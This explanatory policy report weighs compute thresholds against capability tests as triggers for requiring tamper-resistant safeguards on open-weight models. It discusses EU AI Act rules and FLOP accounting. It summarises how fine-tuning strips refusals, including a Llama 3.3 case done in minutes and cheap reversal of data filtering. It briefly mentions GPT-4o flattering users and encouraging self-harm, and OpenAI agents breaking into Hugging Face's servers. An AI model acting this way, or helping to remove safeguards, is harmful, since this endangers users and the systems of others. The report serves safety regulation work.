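# Compute thresholds and capability evaluations as triggers for tamper-resistance requirements on open-weight AI models

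## What is a durability requirement, and why does it need a trigger?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Examples include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot. Developers usually train these models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help with a biological weapon, but anyone who downloads a model can remove the refusals by training it further. A durability requirement is a proposed remedy that would require developers to demonstrate, before publishing a model's weights, that its safeguards survive a determined attempt to remove them.

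Putting every model through this would make little sense, so the rule needs a trigger, a criterion for deciding which models it covers. One candidate is the amount of computation used in training, which the European Union's AI Act uses with its threshold of 10^25 operations. The other is a test of what the model can do. The choice between them depends on what tampering does to a model, how well existing safeguards withstand it, and what compliance would cost.

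### Why publishing weights cannot be undone

Weights are the numbers a developer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A large language model has billions of them. They store what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of the weights and the code to run them has the model. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, likens an open-weight model to a helper that "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with."

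The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and users send it requests, so it can change or withdraw the model if something goes wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two releases by OpenAI. After an April 2025 update of the closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Releasing a model's weights cannot be undone, whereas a developer that keeps them closed can still release them later.

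Developers of closed models rely on several protections at once, and publishing the weights weakens or ends each of them. Filters are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs. A developer can ship them with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. Monitoring depends on requests passing through the developer's servers. Anthropic could find and ban accounts whose use of its closed Claude models might have supported the development of biological weapons, CBS News reports, but nobody can do that for a model running on a stranger's own hardware. Training writes refusals into the weights, so every copy includes them, but anyone who has a copy can change the weights. Tampering means changing a released model to remove its safeguards or to bring out abilities that its developer suppressed.

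Removing a model's safeguards can take little effort. In May 2026, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested a number of altered models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the Financial Times report as carried by The Irish Times, describes how the Financial Times used a tool from GitHub to strip the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused. The tool's author said that, by his own count, people had made more than 3,500 such models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. An altered model's answers may not be useful, however, and whether a model without refusals is dangerous depends on what it knows and can do.

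### Training stages and FLOP

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the model on an enormous body of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. In post-training, the developer refines the model, which includes teaching it to refuse certain requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that gains in capability increasingly come from post-training techniques. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples, and both developers and attackers can do it.

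Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The count is a total, not a speed. A common rule of thumb estimates pretraining FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1/400 of the AI Act's threshold.

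### How much tampering a safeguard withstands

Tamper resistance, or durability, is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands before tampering defeats it. Researchers measure this effort in training steps (one step is one update of the weights after a batch of examples), tokens of training data, FLOP, or money. These units do not convert neatly into one another. A step with a large batch uses far more data and compute than a step with a small one, so two claims of "500 steps" may describe different attacks.

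Tamper resistance is hard to measure. Suppose an attack *a* needs resources C(*a*) to bring the model to an agreed score on a test of dangerous knowledge. The model's tamper resistance is the smallest C(*a*) over all the attacks open to an adversary, who can choose the least demanding one. Testers can try only some attacks and may well miss that one. Every measured figure is therefore an upper limit on the true one, and a safeguard can look strong because the tests were weak.

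Ordinary refusal training is the weakest safeguard; a few dozen to a few hundred steps of fine-tuning usually undo it. Researchers then tried to build resistance into the post-training itself. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) presented a method called TAR, tested it against 26 biosecurity attacks with a default of 500 fine-tuning steps, and concluded that the problem was tractable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that separate tests by Qi and colleagues in 2024 and Che and colleagues in 2025 found that TAR struggled against fine-tuning and also damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. According to Casper and colleagues, the inventors of a defence often report that it withstands thousands of examples or more, while the best result in independent tests is several hundred steps.

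*TamperBench* (2026), a set of standard tests, put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering and found that the defences developers add at the alignment stage were largely unsuccessful. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined defences designed only against fine-tuning. Older, simpler methods that need no fine-tuning raised the success rate of attacks from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

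The strongest approach so far is to filter hazardous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about biological threats. They then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and tested them on questions about harmless biology that serves as a proxy for the dangerous kind. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with post-training safeguards, and the filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities.

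This protection has gaps. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone supplies the relevant document, and no defence in the study withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Filtering also seems to work for precise scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse. The attacks were small in absolute terms, using 300 million tokens, or roughly one part in 1,800 of the model's training data, and taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an adversary who can manage a hundred steps can almost certainly manage thousands. They place more hope in the scarcity of good attack data, since the research dataset they used, together with its tests, cost its makers over $200,000.

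Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard takes less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable data. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at predicting the properties of viruses, and then restored the lost performance by fine-tuning on the removed proteins. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this took 14 to 24 exaFLOP (an exaFLOP is 10^18 FLOP) and cost $47 to $79. A model twenty times larger took at least thirty times as much computation to restore. If that trend held for much bigger models, filtering would give more protection to the models that need it most, but results from models of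 this size are not enough to rely on that.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found similar tentative evidence in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous field. They filtered medical documents out of the pretraining data and, at intervals during pretraining, also trained the model to do badly on some of those documents. In a model with 113 million parameters, this tripled the amount of fine-tuning needed to match an unfiltered model's grasp of medical text. With about a billion parameters, it multiplied the amount by 20, from 0.10 million tokens to 2.09 million. These counts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but they aren't directly comparable because the tests differed. *DETER* measured how well a model predicted medical text, while *Deep Ignorance* measured whether it could answer difficult biology questions. A legal standard of "300 million tokens"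 would therefore mean very little unless it also specified the test.

Even the *Deep Ignorance* result is disputed. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested the same released models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* and argue that filtering may have given them little or no resistance, though they limit this finding to their own runs and budget. Most people who have compared the methods still think the ranking looks sound. But on present evidence, a competent attacker can defeat even the best safeguard on a small model for less than the price of a week's groceries.

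### What the rule would ask, and what it would cost

A workable requirement would have to specify a hazardous field, a test of ability in that field, a budget for the attacker, and a range of attacks. The developer would then show that no attack within that range and budget raises the model's test score above a set limit. Worst-case fine-tuning, in which a developer retrains its own model to be as dangerous as possible, already does some of this. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

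According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk-management initiatives are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions are starting to make some practices legal requirements. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that risk thresholds specific to open-weight models do not yet exist. The framework is a voluntary scheme from the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI.

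Compliance could take little computing power. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* used less than 1% of the FLOP that went into training, and ran for about a day and a half on 80 processors. The drawbacks that matter are lost knowledge and timing. The stricter version of the filter removed more than 8% of the pretraining documents, many of them harmless, and a virologist with honest purposes loses the same abilities as a terrorist. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago, quoted in The Irish Times, also worries that a model without dangerous knowledge may fail to detect harmful use. Developers have to filter before pretraining, so one who learns only at the end that the rule applies may have to retrain the model from scratch.

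### Choosing which models to cover

Most of the thousands of open-weight models could not help anyone do serious harm, however much they were tampered with. Requiring the developers of a small translation model to prove its durability would burden them for no benefit. It would also reduce the benefits of openness. In a July 2026 letter described by CBS News, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that open weights help defenders find and fix vulnerabilities. Hugging Face, for example, had recently used open-weight models to investigate a break-in to its own servers by OpenAI's agents, after closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to models near the frontier of capability for a similar reason, to avoid burdening the rest of the open ecosystem.

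Any trigger will make two kinds of mistake. A miss is a dangerous model that the trigger leaves out, and a false alarm is a harmless model that it catches. Moving the line reduces one at the price of more of the other, and where it should stand depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a given model is dangerous once somebody has tampered with it, *H* the harm that would follow, *r* the share of that harm that durable safeguards would avert, and *c* the cost of compliance. Covering the model is worthwhile when

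*p* × *r* × *H* > *c*.

If the harm averted, *r* × *H*, is a hundred times the cost of complying, the rule should cover any model with more than a one-in-a-hundred chance of being dangerous. Among models just above that threshold, the rule would cover about 99 harmless ones for each dangerous one and still be worth having. Irreversibility also favors broad coverage, since a developer can release a wrongly delayed model later but cannot recall a wrongly released one. Tse and colleagues therefore want evaluation triggers set more conservatively for open weights than for closed ones. A small *r* weakens the case for broad coverage, and *r* is small if an attacker can undo the safeguard for $80 or if an equally capable model without safeguards is already available to download. Someone who thinks durable safeguards are impossible should oppose the rule, whatever its trigger.

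For those who think it can, six properties make one trigger better than another:

1. It tracks the hazard. The models it catches should be those that could do serious harm after tampering, and this is the property that keeps both misses and false alarms down.
2. The developer knows the answer early enough to act on it, which for data filtering means before pretraining begins.
3. It is cheap to apply, including for a small company or a university that turns out to be nowhere near the line.
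4. A regulator or an independent tester can check the result without having to take the developer's word.
5. It is hard to game. A developer should not be able to get under the line by rearranging its work while releasing an equally dangerous model.
6. It is predictable, so that two competent people who apply it to the same model reach the same answer, and a developer can plan a project around it.

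These conflict, especially the first two. The best evidence of what a model can do comes from the finished model, but by then it is too late to filter its training data. Before training starts, a developer knows mostly its own plans, such as how much data and how many processors it will use, and for how long. Training compute is one of these planned quantities, and it is the one European law has adopted.

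## How does a training-compute threshold work in law?

The EU's AI Act classifies a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which places duties on its developer. The Act does not explicitly require durable safeguards, though one of these duties comes close. It is still the best working example of a compute trigger, because its drafters had to settle who measures compute, what counts toward the total, when the developer reports, and what happens when the threshold misclassifies a model.

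### The presumption above 10^25 FLOP

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and fits into many different products. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give the Commission's reading of the law but do not bind the courts, usually count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

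Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, still gives that figure.

The Act also allows benchmarks and other tests to establish that a model has high-impact capabilities, but the Commission must first specify those tests in a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that it can adopt without reopening the Act. Until then, the guidelines require a developer to notify the Commission only if its model passes the compute threshold or if it heavily modifies a model already classified as having systemic risk. A developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold, would not have to notify the Commission even if the model matched the world's best.

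The definition is also relative, and the Commission expects the level that counts as "high-impact" to rise as the most advanced models improve. That works well for a rule about frontier models but poorly for a durability requirement. A model that can help someone make a pathogen in 2026 will be just as able to do so in 2029, even if it has fallen far behind the best models by then.

### Notification and rebuttal

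Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the threshold or it becomes known that it will. The Act's term for developer is "provider", which covers anyone who puts a model on the EU market under their own name, whether for money or free of charge. Companies allocate processors to a large training run long before it starts, so the guidelines ask them to estimate the total compute beforehand and to notify the Commission then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking compute for the rest of the model's life. Further training by the same developer, even after release, counts toward the model's total.

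*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, proposed much the same moment for the warning, when the developer commits resources to pretraining. A developer warned then can still filter its data.

The developer can challenge the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. It bears the burden of proof and must provide actual or forecast benchmark results, and ideally also details of the architecture, data and training methods. Its arguments must manifestly call the presumption into question. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. A developer whose challenge succeeds must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

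The Commission does not accept mitigations, whether in place or planned, as grounds for taking a model out of the class. A developer that had removed virology from its training data could cite this as evidence about the model's abilities, but such filtering barely affects unrelated skills, so the model would probably still rank among the most advanced. It would be sensible for any durability trigger to rule out exemptions based on safeguards too, because otherwise a developer could avoid having its safeguards tested by asserting that they work.

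A rebuttal also succeeds if the developer shows that its model is not among the most capable in general. The developer does not have to address the concern behind a durability rule, which is whether the model, once tampered with, would be useful to someone building a weapon.

### Designation below the threshold

Under the Act, the Commission may use its judgement to designate capable models that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the panel had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

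The criteria in Annex XIII of the Act are the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of benchmarks and evaluations (including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use), the number of registered users, and the model's reach in the EU market. A model is presumed to have a large reach when at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

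The criteria on users suit models offered through a company's own service. People who download a model's weights do not register with the developer, so nobody has a reliable count of them. The annex also has no criterion for whether the weights are public or how easily someone could retrain the model. However, Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), provides that thresholds could take into account how a model reaches the market. The Commission could therefore argue for a lower threshold for open-weight models, though it has not set one.

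The larger weakness is timing. A designated model counts as posing systemic risk only once the Commission informs its developer. No one has to notify the Commission about a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission may first learn of an open-weight model on the day of its release, when it is too late to require durable safeguards.

### What the status obliges a developer to do

Article 55 adds four main duties. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* contains the text of the article.

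Open-source developers also lose an exemption if their model is classified as having systemic risk. Otherwise, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies building on the model, and one based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. Under the guidelines, a licence that restricts use above a certain number of users does not qualify, and Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

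Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to take a model off the market, but for open weights such an order stops only the developer's own distribution. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

The closest thing to a durability requirement is in the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as operational guidance for developers on meeting their duties. The code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. In Measure 5.1, signatories commit to making their safety mitigations sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking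 (tricking a model with clever prompts). They should take account of how they release and distribute the model. Under an appendix, they should also test whether someone could circumvent, deactivate or subvert the mitigations.

This almost certainly gives developers who publish weights a duty to consider tampering. It falls short of a durability requirement, though, because the Code does not define "sufficiently robust" by an attacker's budget, a set of attacks or a score that the tampered model must stay below. One of the Code's example mitigations, listed by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, is fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests, which is the weakest safeguard against tampering. Another is phasing in access, beginning with registered users of a hosted service.

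The measure is strengthened by a general principle in the chapter, under which signatories accept that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. If pretraining data filtering is now the most durable safeguard available, a regulator could argue that a signatory publishing a dangerous model's weights should use it, though no court has tested that reading.

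The Code covers few of the companies that matter most here. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, and the first list of signatories, from August, included none of the large Chinese developers. Companies that have not signed have the same legal duties but must show in some other way that they meet them, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's.

### How to count FLOP

The Commission accepts two methods. In the hardware method, the developer multiplies the number of processors *N*, the time they ran *L* in seconds, their peak speed *H* in FLOP per second, and the share of that peak they actually achieved *U*:

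*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*.

Any well-run data centre records the first three. Utilisation is uncertain because processors spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

The other method works from the model itself. Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two operations. Learning from that token, by working backwards through the network to see how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many again. Together these give the factor of six in the usual rule of thumb:

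*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens.

The formula holds for a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters on every token. Many recent open-weight models are instead mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. For these models, *P* has to be the number of active parameters, meaning those used for each token. The guidelines give the short formula only for dense models. Developers of other models have to multiply the number of passes by the operations in each, which gives roughly the same result as using active parameters.

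Which compute counts toward the threshold is partly a policy choice. Generally, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities counts, including reinforcement learning and other post-training. If the developer merges several models or starts from existing weights, the compute used to train them counts too. Compute used to test the finished model does not count, nor does compute for exploratory experiments that taught the engineers something but did not directly contribute to the model. The rules on synthetic data and on the teacher models in distillation are more contentious, and they determine whether some capable models reach the threshold.

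Developers may use any method they judge accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A model with a reported estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore be above or below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

### Three open-weight models

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (released July 2024) is a dense model, while DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) and Moonshot's Kimi K2 (July 2025) are mixtures of experts. The parameter and token counts below come from the developers' technical reports.

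| Model | Parameters active per token | Parameters in total | Pretraining tokens | FLOP, active parameters | FLOP if all parameters counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | about 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^25 |

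Llama 3.1 used nearly four times the threshold amount of compute, while the other two models used about a third of it. All three were trained on almost the same amount of text, so the gap comes from architecture. A regulator who mistakenly put the total number of parameters into the formula would place both mixture-of-experts models far above the threshold, and above Llama.

These figures cover pretraining only, and the Commission's count would be somewhat higher. For DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2 to exceed the threshold, post-training would have to use about twice as much compute as pretraining. Other models are closer to the threshold. Z.AI's GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It would exceed the threshold if post-training used 46% as much compute as pretraining.

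The hardware method gives a similar result for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI reported 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit arithmetic. That is 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP even at full utilisation, and 3.7 × 10^24 at the Commission's 50%. The model is one of the few open-weight models with a published tampering test, but the threshold did not oblige OpenAI to run one unless the company left out other compute that the guidelines would count.

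### Modified models and the one-third rule

People who modify a model with public weights can become legally responsible for the result. In the Commission's reading, they become the modified model's provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier cannot know or estimate that compute, the cut-off for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A modifier of such a model who exceeds the cut-off takes on the systemic-risk duties, including notification.

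The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models alike, since training on a given amount of extra data takes more compute for a larger model. It concedes that few modifications reach the cut-off today.

Tampering takes far less compute than the one-third rule requires to make someone a provider. The heaviest attack in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments would have to be some 600 times larger to reach that threshold. A high threshold makes sense for honest users, whom the Commission does not want to burden for every small adaptation, and criminals would be unlikely to comply anyway. It also leaves responsibility for small, dangerous modifications with the original developer, if with anyone. The guidelines justify making large modifiers responsible by arguing that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how such changes affect systemic risk, but a developer can easily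 foresee a low-compute fine-tuning attack.

### Checking a declared figure

Outsiders cannot see a training run, so a compute trigger depends on whether a regulator can check what a developer reports. The options Erben and colleagues list for checking include agreement between the two counting methods, whistleblower protection, and monitoring of large computing clusters. They consider verifiability one of compute's main advantages, since a cloud company can confirm how many processors a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

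The two methods are easy to compare where a developer has published the inputs to both, as Meta and DeepSeek have. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. At peak speed, that would be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, so the parameter method's 3.8 × 10^25 implies a utilisation of about 35%. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million hours on H800 processors, which have the same peak speed, and the same calculation gives 33%. Both rates are plausible for large training runs. A rate of 5% would suggest that the developer had left out tokens or a whole stage of training, and a rate above 100% would be impossible.

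The check is less precise than it looks. If the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation replaces the implied rate, Llama's total rises to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 45% higher and outside the permitted error. Arithmetic precision can cause a larger discrepancy. DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit numbers, which these processors handle twice as fast as 16-bit ones, but under the guidelines every operation counts equally whatever its precision. At the 8-bit peak and 50% utilisation, DeepSeek's processor-hours would come to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold and three times the result from the parameter method. An honest developer could arrive at either number, so a regulator would need the measured utilisation rather than an assumed one.

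A dishonest developer could understate both the hours and the tokens, and the two compute estimates would still agree. Publishing the weights helps a little, because anyone can then count the parameters and calculate how many operations a pass takes. But the regulator can't tell from the weights how many tokens the model was trained on. To find out, it needs training logs, invoices, power records, or an insider, all of which are hard to get from a company that trains on its own cluster outside Europe.

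The Commission can now demand documents and information under Article 91 of the Act and evaluate models itself under Article 92. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page sets out the detailed rules on access to models, which have been in force since 10 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has also opened a channel for whistleblowers. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* says one group of requests concerned security, independent evaluation and monitoring after release. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

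### The American figure of 10^26

American rules set a threshold ten times higher and require less. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to report their plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests to the federal government. The threshold was lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order covered models even if they had safeguards against misuse, much as the Commission refuses to count mitigations in a rebuttal. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

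California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with the same compute threshold and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires developers to make safeguards tamper-resistant.

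An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and would have required the developer's testing to address what others might do to the model after training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that a rule aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might prove as dangerous.

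None of the open-weight models discussed above reaches the US threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would need more than two and a half times its pretraining compute to reach it.

### Whether to revise the European figure

Article 51(3) of the AI Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold by delegated act when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms or hardware have improved. Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which can be extended by another three.

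In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a report for the news service MLex, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that tens of models were expected to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one by April 2026. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 models above the threshold by June 2025. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for picking out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would make 10^25 FLOP too low. The amendments that entered into force in July 2026 left the threshold unchanged.

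The case for raising the 10^25 FLOP threshold is strong if its purpose is to follow the frontier, because more developers can afford that much compute each year and the Commission has limited staff to assess those that notify it. But more efficient training also means that a given capability needs less compute each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold if its purpose is to catch models at a fixed level of danger. Article 51(3) refers to both the state of the art and algorithmic improvements, but does not specify whether the threshold should rise or fall.

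The choice is starker for open-weight models. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would exclude Llama 3.1 405B, the only one of the models discussed above that it now covers. Lowering it to 3 × 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3 but, counting only pretraining, miss Kimi K2 by less than 1%. That gap is well within the 30% error the Commission allows in compute estimates.

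## How well does training compute track dangerous capability?

The choice between a threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP and one of 10^26 depends on how capable models trained with that much compute are. Among models of the same generation, training compute predicts general ability fairly well, but it predicts particular hazards, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, much less well. The compute needed to reach any given level of ability also falls every year, so models trained with compute at a fixed threshold gradually become more capable.

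### From compute to general ability

During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually followed, so a lower loss means better prediction. Researchers have found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add compute:

*L* ≈ *L*₀ + *a* × *F*^(−*s*)

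Here *F* is the training compute, *L*₀ is the loss that no amount of training removes, and *a* and *s* are constants fitted to training runs. The exponent *s* is small. If it is 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute removes only about 11% of the removable loss. With these fitted relationships, called scaling laws, a company can train a few small models and forecast how well a large one will predict text before paying to train it.

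In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) connect training compute to risk through three correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and predicting text well is not in itself useful or dangerous. All three correlations are imperfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

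More recent data bear on the stretch from compute to general capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, or standard tests. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability *S* and the benchmark's difficulty *D*:

score = σ(α × (*S* − *D*)),

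where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1 and α reflects how widely the difficulty of the questions varies. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. GPT-4, from March 2023, comes out at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 at 2.65.

The scale is built without using training compute, yet capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Within families of Meta's Llama models that share a training recipe, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That estimate comes from only twelve models from one company, and it ranges from about 0.28 to 0.46 across families.

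Training compute tracks capability less closely across models trained in different ways. GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest model when it came out, scores 2.09. The much smaller o1-mini, which OpenAI trained to reason step by step, scores 2.16.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler acknowledge that training compute is a crude proxy for risk but still consider it the best starting point for regulation. They credit it with six features, five of which a durability trigger needs: it tracks risk to some degree, it is easy to measure, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can verify it, and it is difficult to evade. A developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold ends up with a weaker model, whereas one facing a benchmark threshold might make its model score badly on that benchmark while losing little other capability.

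Training compute also tracks cost. At $1.80 an hour for an H100 processor, a 10^25 FLOP training run is estimated to cost about $7 million and a 10^26 run $70 million. A high threshold therefore doesn't affect universities and small companies, so they need no separate exemption.

Training compute also has a decent record of identifying the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was near the top, points out that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. If new dangers first appear in the most capable models, a compute threshold will catch them. That argument applies to the first model to become dangerous, but a durability requirement must also cover later ones, which may take far less compute to train.

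### Hooker's critique

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) concludes that the compute thresholds in American and European rules are shortsighted and likely to fail. She argues that nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations over any other number, and that the relationship between compute and performance is changing too fast for any fixed number to work.

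Hooker's evidence is mostly about small models overtaking large ones. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters did better than Falcon with 180 billion, and Aya 23 with 8 billion easily beat BLOOM with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores of models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker credits better data, new training methods and distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one.

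These comparisons show less than they seem to. They count parameters rather than compute, and a model with a twentieth of the parameters trained on five times as much text uses a quarter of the compute. The better-performing models are also newer. That is a problem for a threshold that stays fixed for years, but it does not show that compute matters little among models built at the same time with the same methods.

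Hooker's point about prediction is harder to answer. Scaling laws forecast loss, while a regulator wants to know when a model will become able to do something dangerous. Hooker reports that code generation ability has grown predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but that other abilities scale erratically. Many published scaling laws rest on fewer than a hundred data points, because each point requires paying to train a model. Heim and Koessler accept that capabilities sometimes jump while loss improves smoothly, but add that some jumps are only apparent, because tests often give no credit for a nearly correct answer. Either way, no scaling law shows that models become able to help with bioweapons at 10^25 FLOP.

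Hooker's third objection to compute thresholds applies to closed models but not to open-weight ones. She points out that a threshold treats two models trained with the same FLOP alike, even if one is much safer because it has had safety training. When the weights are public, anyone can remove ordinary safety training in a few hundred fine-tuning steps, so treating the two models alike is correct.

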